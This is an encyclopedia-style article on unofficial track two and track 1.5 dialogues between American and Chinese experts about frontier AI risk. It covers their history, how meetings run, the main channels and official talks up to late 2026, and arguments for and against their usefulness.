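# Unofficial dialogues on frontier AI risk between states and companies

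## What unofficial dialogues are and which ones discuss frontier AI

Unofficial dialogues on frontier AI risk are recurring private meetings in which people from rival countries discuss the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The participants cannot bind their governments. Most are scientists, retired diplomats and military officers, and think-tank researchers. Staff of the companies that build the systems attend less often. The dangers range from misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen, to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

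The best-documented of these dialogues bring Chinese participants together with Americans or other Westerners, since American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading systems. The American and Chinese governments rarely talk to each other about AI. They held their first official session in Geneva in May 2024 and their second in September 2026, and unofficial meetings continued in between.

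### The tracks

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means repeated unofficial talks between people who hold no government post and cannot commit their state. In track 1.5, some serving officials join in a private capacity, so they can listen and speak freely, and their government can disown what they say.

The term "track two" goes back to 1981, when the psychiatrist William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville used it in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article in the journal *Foreign Policy*. They argued that leaders in a conflict have to look strong and wary in front of their own public, so they plan for the worst from the other side, which sees this and does the same. Private citizens don't face that pressure and can test whether the adversary is open to reason. Davidson and Montville meant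 this second track to supplement official diplomacy, which still has to make the agreements.

Practitioners today describe a more practical aim. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, published a week before a September 2026 summit in Washington, the dialogues are meant to build understanding and work toward policy recommendations that both sides can accept. Think tanks and universities often run the meetings, which also cover many subjects other than AI, including nuclear disarmament and climate change.

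Meetings don't always fit these labels neatly. An American veteran of a track two series on military AI recalled a remark there by "a Chinese official", and if that person was in office at the time, the session was strictly speaking track 1.5. Chinese universities, think tanks and industry associations also answer to the party-state in a way that their American counterparts don't answer to the US government, so Chinese participants without a government post are still closer to their government than their American equivalents are to theirs.

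A secret back channel is official diplomacy, although it can look like an unofficial dialogue from outside. When Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 1971 without telling the press, he was the president's national security adviser, and what he said there was American policy. A retired general at a track two meeting has no instructions to speak for the government. Still, governments sometimes use these meetings to communicate with each other. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that the American side used track two dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. The negotiation itself went through formal channels.

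Scientific conferences also bring American and Chinese researchers together, but they meet there to present results. Nobody selects two delegations or drafts advice to two governments. Lobbying goes in one direction, from a company or group to a government whose decision it wants to change. In September 2026, American AI companies publicly pressed for a global agreement to slow the development of cutting-edge AI. KPBS reported that the campaign was poorly received in China. It was advocacy rather than dialogue because Chinese counterparts had not helped work out the proposal.

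### How a meeting runs

Outsiders seldom see a whole meeting, but two published accounts together cover most of the steps from invitation to debriefing. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, two American participants describe a series on military AI that met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the official talks in Geneva. Participants themselves issued the other account, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The National Committee is an American non-profit whose exchanges with China go back to 1972, when it co-hosted the Chinese table-tennis team's tour of the United States.

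A convener on each side organizes the meeting. For the digital economy dialogue, these are the National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund, which held their eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The public learns least about how meetings are funded. The text of the 2025 round gives no budget, and DefenseScoop named neither the convener nor the funder of the Thailand meeting. This information matters because a dialogue that depends on grants from a government or an AI company has a reason to please its funder.

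The conveners then look for participants with access. Both of DefenseScoop's interviewees joined after they retired from government. One of them, Jack Shanahan, a former Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The digital economy dialogue recruits more widely, from former officials and experts in academia, think tanks and industry. Its Chinese delegation in 2025 included the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the chairman of two silicon-wafer companies.

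The discussions are normally off the record. Many conveners use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. This is meant to let people depart from their government's position without facing consequences at home. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who attended several sessions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that participants also feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Candour can make for uncomfortable exchanges. In a discussion of acceptable error rates during one session of the military series, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans asked whether he could live with a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" The American who told the story to DefenseScoop was not sure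 whether he was joking.

The groups' agendas differ considerably. The digital economy group reviews what both governments did over the past year, then discusses semiconductors, AI, wireless networks and the state of official contacts. The military group stays with one theme for years. Around 2020, when Shanahan joined, it was writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. For example, the Chinese term for what an American might call a "system" was translated as "platform". The group then moved on to the testing and evaluation of military AI, and in 2024 it planned to discuss generative AI and its possible use in chemical and biological weapons.

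The scenario exercise is what most distinguishes such a meeting from an ordinary seminar. DefenseScoop's anonymous interviewee described one in which the conveners invent two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one hits an aircraft of the other and kills the pilot. The players on the side that fired know that nobody ordered the strike and that an algorithm went wrong. They have to convince the other side, but they can't, because nobody believes such a claim in a tense relationship. Only evidence from before the accident could help: safety standards, test records, and some openness about how the system works. The exercise also had a tactical purpose. As the interviewee saw it, the Chinese participants preferred to settle on broad principles, and the Americans wanted to show them that principles would be no use in a real accident.

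The group then drafted standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's government lead an inquiry into its armed forces, so the participants worked on how one side could trust that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The Americans hoped to finalise these standards in Thailand.

The last step is reporting to officials. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon staff from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it had a second meeting scheduled for afterwards. Much of the other reporting is informal. Former officials "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues, according to one participant, who could only hope that the Chinese side did the same. The digital economy group reports more openly, through a consensus statement that participants publish in their own names, with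 recommendations to both governments and a list of delegates.

### The main American-Chinese channels

Five channels come up most often. The Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are both think tanks in Washington.

| Channel | Start | Conveners | Participants | Subject | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 2019 | Brookings; Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former officials, retired officers, scholars | AI and national security | In part, in essays by participants |
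| Military-AI dialogue (Thailand, May 2024) | AI on the agenda since about 2018 | DefenseScoop named none | Former officials and officers, other experts with government ties | Autonomous weapons, testing of military AI | Draft standards; no publication reported |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin | AI scientists, governance experts, some Chinese industry representatives | Frontier AI risks, including loss of control | Yes, joint statements |
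| Digital economy dialogue | Eighth round in October 2025 | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, think-tank and industry experts | Chips, AI, wireless networks | Yes, recommendations with names |
| CSIS economic dialogue | Not reported | CSIS; Chinese partner not reported | Policy experts, among them Scott Kennedy of CSIS | Economics, including AI | Not reported |

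Only the International Dialogues on AI Safety have frontier AI as their main subject. The other four treat AI as a weapons question or as one item on an economic agenda, though frontier risks sometimes come up there too. The next topic on the military group's list was general-purpose language models that help someone design a chemical weapon, which is a frontier risk by any definition. The digital economy group recommended in 2025 that the two countries agree not to mount cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. It also called for a separate high-level dialogue among leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, which suggests that its members did not think their own forum was the right place for the subject. They considered spinning off their own AI discussion, but it would have been about commercial deployment, including commercial best practice on safety.

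The closest thing to a full count is in *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It counted eight track 1.5 and track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, some of which may not have had an American side. Concordia AI appears to have counted series rather than single meetings, since it treated the International Dialogues on AI Safety as one dialogue although they had already met twice. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. Concordia AI put the number of unofficial dialogues between the United States and China alone, on all subjects, at more than 40. It also found that most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with few academic scientists, industry representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

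In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, cited a higher count by Concordia AI of 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. He gave the number while writing about dialogues that deal with AI safety risks, but did not explain whether it includes track 1.5, whether every series is still active, or how many of the 12 are mainly about frontier systems. The number of dialogues may well have grown from eight to 12 in a little over two years, given how much attention the subject gained, but the definitions could also have changed between the counts.

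### The official talks

Against this background the official record is short.

- November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California to set up a government dialogue on AI.
- 14 May 2024: Officials met in Geneva for the first session. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, recounted that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to China.
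- November 2024: Biden and Xi stated that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026: During President Donald Trump's visit to China, he and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter.
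- 20 September 2026: The talks came about four months after the agreement. In Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported.
- 25 September 2026: After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communication about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

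China's commerce ministry called the September session the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but the ministry meant the first such dialogue under the economic and trade consultations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The AI talks are now part of those consultations.

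It is hard to establish whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November Bessent spoke about the new dialogue to the National Committee, which also convenes the digital economy talks. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

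The American side claimed more. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

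All of that came from the leaders' meeting, and the dialogue itself was still to come. The two sides had confirmed 27 November for its next session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news group UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No report that it took place had surfaced in news coverage from 25 November on, so whether the session happened and what it produced are unknown.

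## The view that unofficial talks prepare official agreements

Few defenders of these dialogues claim that a group of scientists and retired officials can produce an agreement between two governments. They claim that the group can do slow preparatory work that governments need and seldom find time for. Diplomats, political scientists and social psychologists have each supplied part of the argument, and the parts fit together as a chain:

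1. Participants learn what the other side fears.
2. They settle a common vocabulary.
3. Repeated meetings show who is reliable.
4. Participants draft options that either government can disown.
5. They brief officials or take office themselves.
6. Officials adopt one of the options.

Most doubts about the argument concern its last two steps, which depend on officials who may have no interest in the meeting. The first four take place among people who chose to attend.

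### Why officials would listen

R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former American officials with seven years' experience of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, defended the idea in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Edelman argued that officials don't have time to sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders to explore directions for them. He said an unofficial group can never claim better access than official negotiators and can only hope to bring better ideas. Governments meanwhile keep "total deniability".

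Deniability is useful because official proposals are risky. If an American official suggests that the two countries exchange test results on dangerous models, she reveals what her government wants, and a Chinese refusal has diplomatic consequences. If a retired official suggests the same thing at an unofficial meeting, each government can learn how the other reacts without taking responsibility for the proposal. The drawback is that the Chinese participants can't tell whether anyone in Washington supports it.

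Hass pointed to the official session in Geneva in 2024 as a warning. He called it "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. The session is a good example of what happens without preparation, but Hass proposed that diplomats do the groundwork. His example supports unofficial talks only if those talks do some of the groundwork that diplomats skip.

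The usual explanation of why governments take experts' advice comes from political science. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, argued that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often don't know where their country's interests lie. They turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in the subject. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, tests for deciding which evidence counts, and a policy project. In AI, such a network might consist of researchers in both countries who would accept slower progress to avoid a catastrophe, agree on how training can produce a system that deceives its operators, accept the same experiments as evidence of such deception, and work together on rules for testing models before release.

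A profession is not an epistemic community by this definition, because its members, such as economists or biologists, share methods but not a purpose. Interest groups have a common purpose but lack shared causal beliefs. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which lobbyists don't do.

The experts gain influence after a crisis or an alarming finding shakes officials' confidence in what they know. They explain the causes and the likely consequences of each course of action, and officials may come to see their country's interests differently. If experts in several countries give the same explanation, their governments can move toward compatible policies without being forced to. The cases in the special issue include the protection of the ozone layer. To make their influence last, experts need posts in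 ministries, advisory bodies and international organisations.

Haas also wrote that some officials consult experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame later. When experts disagree, politics tends to settle the matter. Even a firm consensus may not lead to cooperation. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, new expert knowledge showed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. He concluded from a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. That is discouraging for AI, since presidents now discuss it at summits.

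Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the same theory to nuclear arms control and attributed a key role to an American network of experts. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most research for focusing on groups of scientists and single cases. The theory is therefore less informative about the mixed groups that discuss AI, which may include retired generals and specialists in trade law.

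### Inside the room

Haas was referring to knowledge of physical and social processes, and he deliberately excluded guesses about what other states intend. But American and Chinese officials want to know both how powerful AI systems behave and what the other government will do with them.

Over several decades, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman ran what he called problem-solving workshops, mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. These were small, private, nonbinding meetings of politically influential people. The two sides explored each other's needs and fears, then looked together for solutions that would address both. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, Kelman contrasted such solutions with ordinary settlements, whose terms depend heavily on how much power each party has.

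Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) adapted such methods to AI in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of meetings on catastrophic failures of advanced AI. The guide is for meetings with mostly technical participants from at least American and Chinese institutions and no government representatives. They expected the meetings to help people with influence over AI understand the dangers better, and thought they could lead to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or a global regulator. They drew on three earlier sets of meetings, on handbooks for track two organisers and on their own experience, and acknowledged the weakness of each. The handbooks, for example, deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country.

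If the first step works, a participant can describe the other side's worry in words that side accepts, and can better predict its behaviour. Guest and his co-authors retell a case from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser who wrote one of those handbooks in 2015. Two groups each believed that their own politics was complicated and the other side's was orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

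The step fails when participants recite their government's position, and it can also fail when they listen closely, because what they learn may alarm them. Guest, Aird and Heide had repeatedly seen people react to warnings about very powerful AI by wanting their own group to build it faster. They therefore advised facilitators to keep returning to safety and to spend little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages each side to think about winning. The drawback is that many officials most need to discuss their fears about the other side's military plans.

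Translation can cause trouble at the second step, as the military-AI group found when "system" became "platform". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American may read a joint sentence about *anquan* as a promise to prevent accidents, while a Chinese reader also sees protection from foreign interference. Guest and his colleagues recommended bilingual glossaries and noted that a shared glossary seems to have helped American-Chinese cooperation on nuclear security. A good way to test a glossary is to have both delegations classify the same incident, because different answers would show that they still disagree about what the agreed terms cover.

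In the third step, participants learn whose word they can rely on. Kelman called the result "working trust", a pragmatic confidence that the other side has its own interest in making peace last. It doesn't require participants to like each other. Edelman similarly described the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as resting on mutual interest because mutual trust was missing. Outsiders would recognize working trust when participants keep confidences, send the paper they promised, and report accurately what their officials think.

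Unofficial talks can fail to prepare official agreements for reasons that have little to do with the participants. Kelman warned that old distrust survives beneath new attitudes and can return fully when circumstances change. Guest and colleagues add that a company or ministry may do the opposite of what its own expert said in the talks, and the other participants may conclude that the expert lied, when she had no say in the decision. They want organisers to make clear from the start how little influence some participants have.

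By the fourth step the group should have something in writing. Jones wanted participants to analyse the problem together and then develop options that wouldn't come up in ordinary bargaining. When the full group gets stuck, he recommended handing the question to a few specialists, and gave the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who share the experience of serving on submarines. A draft is good enough when an official could work from it directly. For example, a draft on AI incidents should specify which incidents count, who calls whom, and how soon, rather than just state that the two sides should communicate. But the more a draft looks like a treaty, the more likely officials are to think that private citizens are conducting foreign policy without permission.

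### Why one meeting rarely suffices

Participants need more than one meeting to build a track record of reliability. Suppose a participant says in May that her ministry would not object to an exchange on testing methods. When the group meets again in October, the others know whether she was right. She knew in May that they would find out, so she had a reason to be careful that she would not have had at a one-off conference, where she could have said whatever sounded helpful.

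Timing is another reason. If Haas is right that officials look for advice after a shock, a group that starts meeting then is too late, because it still has to agree on definitions while officials are choosing between drafts. A group that has met for years may have a text ready, although it can't know when anyone will want it.

Progress is also uneven. Hass said that some rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue felt unproductive, and then productivity rose suddenly. A funder who judged the series by one bad round would have closed it too early. But participants in a dialogue that is making no progress could use the same argument to justify continuing, so organisers need some evidence of progress, such as a definition that both sides have begun to use at home.

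Organisers who repeat a dialogue have to decide whom to invite back. Guest and his co-authors saw advantages both in keeping the same people, who build stronger relationships and know the rules, and in bringing in new ones, who widen the network. They left the balance to the organisers. Organisers of AI dialogues have an extra reason to replace some participants, because technical knowledge from 2023 is of limited use in judging a system released in 2026.

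### Getting ideas out of the room

Researchers use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas, or of people who hold them, from an unofficial dialogue into government decision-making. Transfer was the ultimate goal of Kelman's workshops, and it is the hardest step to achieve. *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, a 1976 article by Kelman and Stephen Cohen, raised the possibility that changing participants' minds and transferring the change to policy have conflicting requirements. People far from power can think freely but have nobody to brief, while people close enough to brief a minister guard what they say because of that access. The handbooks recommend participants who are both well connected and willing to look beyond official positions, though such people are hard to find.

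Briefings, such as the military-AI group's meetings with Pentagon staff, are the easiest part of the fifth step to observe. It takes longer for a participant to be appointed to office, but an official who helped write an option needs no briefing on it. Either route can fail, since officials may listen but take no action on the paper, or an election may remove from office everyone the participants knew.

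Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 book *Talking to the Enemy*, a study of regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, adds a stage missing from the six steps. In her account, participants first change their own views, then their ideas spread to a wider circle at home, and only then can official policy change. An idea that reaches a minister directly may still fail if legislators, the press and the armed forces have never heard of it.

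The sixth step succeeds only if officials adopt something they would not otherwise have adopted. Similar wording in a dialogue's draft and a later official text is weak evidence of this, since both may have borrowed from a third source. Haas proposed a more demanding test, in which the researcher identifies the experts and their beliefs, traces their contacts with officials, and works out which other decisions were realistic at the time. She then compares countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, before and after that activity. This comparison is hard to make for AI because there are only two leading powers, and both take part in the same dialogues.

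Most of the evidence on transfer comes from ethnic and territorial conflicts. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) reviewed earlier studies in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*. In one of these, Ronald Fisher compared nine violent, long-running conflicts in 2005 and found that unofficial workshops often had a positive impact on the wider peace effort. Studies of the Israeli-Palestinian case, including one by Çuhadar in 2009, also found some transfer, but more to the negotiation process than to its outcome, which is roughly the difference between helping the parties negotiate and shaping the terms they sign. If the same holds for AI, participants can expect to help officials prepare for a session more often than to see their own clauses in a treaty.

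Çuhadar and Dayton counted 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed 19 of the people who ran them. The organisers had many ideas about when transfer works, but nobody had validated them, and few organisers planned how to reach decision-makers. Worryingly, projects designed to produce ideas for an agreement fell from 28 during the peace process to nine after the official talks had failed and the second Palestinian uprising had begun in 2000, while projects aimed purely at relationships stayed at 14.

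The Oslo accord of 1993 is the best-known case in which unofficial talks seem to have led to an official agreement. Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) met unofficially under Norwegian sponsorship, the leaders on both sides took over the talks, and an official agreement followed. Kelman's part was less direct. Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, judged his workshops influential in the phase before the negotiations. According to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, many people credit him with helping to lay the groundwork for the accord, but the center is his own institution at Harvard, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight. Tibon (2017) reported in the newspaper *Haaretz* that Kelman had held more than 60 workshops and meetings, none of which gained the official acceptance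 that Oslo did, though many participants were or became influential.

Unofficial talks were needed more at Oslo than they are for AI. Israel had refused for years to deal officially with the PLO, so unofficial contacts filled a gap. The American and Chinese governments have embassies and summits and can talk about AI whenever they choose. Oslo also shows that reaching the sixth step doesn't guarantee a lasting result, because the peace process it started later collapsed.

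Rouhana, who had run workshops with Kelman, sharply criticised the theory in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*. He wrote that most organisers leave their larger goals undefined and can't explain how changing a few participants would change a conflict between two societies. He also warned that organisers have psychological reasons to overestimate their own impact. He wanted them to state in advance what they expect to change and through whom, though he didn't ask for proof in every case because historical causes are hard to isolate.

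A hypothetical example shows why this demand is fair. If each of the six steps had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Defenders can accept a rate like that because meetings take few resources compared with the damage from the disasters they might help prevent. But at that rate most dialogues would have no results to show, and one famous success is weak evidence of how often others will succeed.

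### Three levels of agreement about a danger

The chain begins with each side's fears, and officials will act on the options it produces only if those fears are similar enough. Shared threat perception means that the two sides agree that a danger exists, agree on how urgent it is, and agree that each needs the other to reduce it. Participants can agree on the first point alone. For example, they can agree that a terrorist group might use an AI system to help make a biological weapon, but disagree about how urgent that danger is or whether they need each other to reduce it.

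At the first level, both sides name the same danger. Edelman reported that Chinese participants were among those who told him they were seriously concerned about the combination of AI and biology. That is encouraging, but no government loses anything by opposing terrorists, and the same phrase can cover different worries. One person may be thinking of a chatbot that repeats textbook facts, another of a system that tells an untrained person why his lab culture died and what to try next. To check whether they agree, the two delegations could separately write down how a terrorist group would get from the first prompt to a working weapon, then compare the steps. Agreement on those steps is what Haas meant by shared causal beliefs.

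Agreeing on how urgent the danger is can be harder. Suppose a Chinese biologist and an American one both call it serious. One may believe that hands-on laboratory skill will remain the obstacle for years, so that chatbots don't matter much yet, while the other expects the next generation of models to remove that obstacle. Only the second would delay a product this year because of the danger. The group could make progress by agreeing in advance on an experiment and on the result that would alarm them both. For example, novices could attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model. An official who accepts the result may still rank the danger below chip controls or winning the technological race.

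Suppose both governments think the danger is real and pressing. The US government might still try to deal with it alone, by restricting American models, checking orders at American companies that make DNA, and stockpiling vaccines. Officials at the third level understand why this would not be enough. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a capable model (the learned numbers that make it work), the terrorists can download it and run it anywhere. China has the same problem with American models. Each side then has a reason to ask for something only the other can provide, such as a warning when a model passes a dangerous threshold, or a common test before release. Such a request is the best sign that officials have reached the third level, because making it means admitting dependence on a rival.

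However, an official who accepts the same facts but believes that the other side will never test its models properly may decide instead to slow that side's AI industry with tighter export controls. For that official, agreement on the first two levels strengthens the case for confrontation. Much therefore depends on the working trust that participants build at the third step of the chain, and on whether anyone in government shares it.

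Terrorism is also an easier example than most, because neither government wants the group to succeed. With tools for cyberattacks, each government may want the capability for itself while hoping the other won't have it, which makes the third level much harder to reach.

Each side may skip safety measures because it assumes that the other will skip them. Organisers can help with this problem of reciprocity. Guest and colleagues suggested publishing a short account after a meeting so that people in both countries learn that experts on the other side are worried too. A consensus statement conveys that shared worry more forcefully, though a government still can't learn what its rival will do from the signatures of private citizens.

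Publicity can drive away the people whose views matter most, so Guest, Aird and Heide recommended the Chatham House Rule and, in some cases, keeping the list of participants secret. As a compromise, organisers could name only the participants who benefit from it. They also recommended funders without a political reputation and neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. Inviting experts from other countries might make the meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But the ten countries that had produced the most AI research were those two, India and seven clear American allies, so a wider guest list could easily leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered.

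## The view that such talks change little or can be exploited

Some sceptics think unofficial dialogues are harmless but useless. Others think one government uses them against the other. Between them they make four arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Much of the evidence comes from older dialogues on nuclear weapons and regional security, because few outsiders have studied the AI meetings.

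### Who attends

People who spend a week discussing AI accidents with a rival country's experts mostly believe already that such discussions are worthwhile, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the Pentagon or the Chinese leadership would accept. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005) describes this problem in security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, where open-minded participants were often self-selected believers in dialogue who had little influence on officials and didn't represent mainstream opinion at home.

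Inviting tougher people doesn't solve the problem. Kaye also met participants who came only to restate known positions because they feared censure at home. These were often officials attending in a private capacity.

Organisers narrow the group further by choosing whom to invite. Kraft (2000) noted in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* that organisers there kept inviting the same people and leaving others out. Critics accused the meetings of "group-think", and some campaigning groups hesitated to attend, fearing they would only legitimise the status quo. According to a commentary on the website China-US Focus, the predominance of foreign-policy and military experts in the AI dialogues can narrow the discussion to geopolitics.

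Powerful participants can also influence who is invited. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 American think tanks. Several said that Fu Ying, then head of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, worked mainly with American scholars sympathetic to Beijing's view and kept out those who would challenge it.

The AI talks may disproportionately attract optimists too. In a small survey by Kimmel, participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues were more optimistic than former American officials about what government talks could achieve on nearly every topic, though this may also be because the participants know more about AI.

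Selection makes the participants' agreement poor evidence of their governments' views, but it does less damage to their practical work. A good procedure for investigating an accident is useful even if only enthusiasts wrote it. Some participants also reach people who would never attend. Kaye reported that an Israeli participant associated with the right-wing Likud party used his contacts from a dialogue to arrange meetings between Jordanian officials and Benjamin Netanyahu, who was not yet prime minister. Two participants in a dialogue between India and Bangladesh later became ministers, which helped the two countries settle a dispute over the water of the Ganges. Kaye considered such direct influence exceptional.

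Organisers could partly address the objection by inviting some people who doubt that cooperation is possible and recording whether they change their minds. The talks might instead increase doubt. One Israeli in Kaye's study began to question the value of such meetings after a heated exchange with an Egyptian about nuclear weapons.

### Whom the Chinese participants answer to

When a Chinese scholar says she worries about loss of control, the American participants often can't tell whether the opinion is her own or one her institute has cleared. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, describes Chinese policy organisations as "white gloves" of the party-state, meaning that they act for it while appearing separate. They have only "guided autonomy" when they advise on policy. Xi has also given think tanks the job of improving China's image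 abroad through track 1.5 and track two meetings, according to *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, from the Indian think tank CSEP.

According to the Hoover interviews, Chinese hosts needed central government approval for a dialogue's topics and foreign participants. New rules generally limited Chinese scholars to one foreign trip a year, and some institutions held their passports. One American gave up on track two because he heard little beyond "the Xi Catechism". Others felt that information flowed only one way, since some Chinese visitors arrived with lists of questions that seemed to come from government officials. Some of the Chinese organisations that host dialogues have links to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

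These are Americans' impressions from 2018, but Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) describes something similar in the field of AI. Chinese experts argue constantly about how to govern the technology, though rarely in public, and few dare to contradict national policy. Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma can't tour the world promoting his own ideas about regulation as Sam Altman of OpenAI does.

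The best reply is that Chinese participants do depend on the state, and that this is part of their value. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, found that no Chinese expert works fully independently, yet some influence what the leadership says. Their influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and how clearly it signals that it wants advice. After the leadership asked think tanks for more input in 2015, analysts at two institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, both fairly distant from the central government, influenced the leadership's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance. Well-connected university scholars had some influence even when the state showed little interest in scholars' advice.

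Even a scripted participant can be informative. The Americans can ask follow-up questions to learn which parts of the official position are firm and which are vague. A Chinese scholar told one of Hoover's interviewees that his side writes a report after every meeting with an American expert. Sceptics regard such reports as intelligence gathering, but the reports also take American concerns to Chinese officials, which is what supporters of the dialogues want. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counted more than 1,900 active Chinese think tanks and called them key to policymaking. It concluded that exchanges can still yield important insights if foreigners are realistic about their partners' position.

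This reply is limited because Mokry studied changes in what Chinese leaders said, which is easier to influence than what they do. Also, if the participants are mainly useful for reaching the state, their signatures on a joint warning about AI are weak evidence that independent Chinese scientists share the concern.

### The autonomy dilemma

Kelman and Cohen had suspected that access to officials limits free thinking. Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma". He based the idea on a network of Southeast Asian institutes that had met the region's foreign ministers every year since 1993. In 1997 some of its members drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Others objected that the statement would interfere in another country's affairs, and the network never released it, although copies reached some ministers. Activist groups outside the network could speak freely but had no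 audience able to act on what they said.

*Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy*, from the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), reprints Kraft's essay with a postscript from 2009. The council is one of his examples. Supporters had thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with China, but China agreed to join only if the members never discussed the subject and didn't let Taiwan form its own committee. In 2009 the Chinese committee still wanted a list of Taiwanese scholars approved in advance. Such concessions kept China in the council, and the council's study groups increasingly took part in the work of the region's official security forum. But the council had given up discussing Taiwan, the subject for which an unofficial forum seemed most useful.

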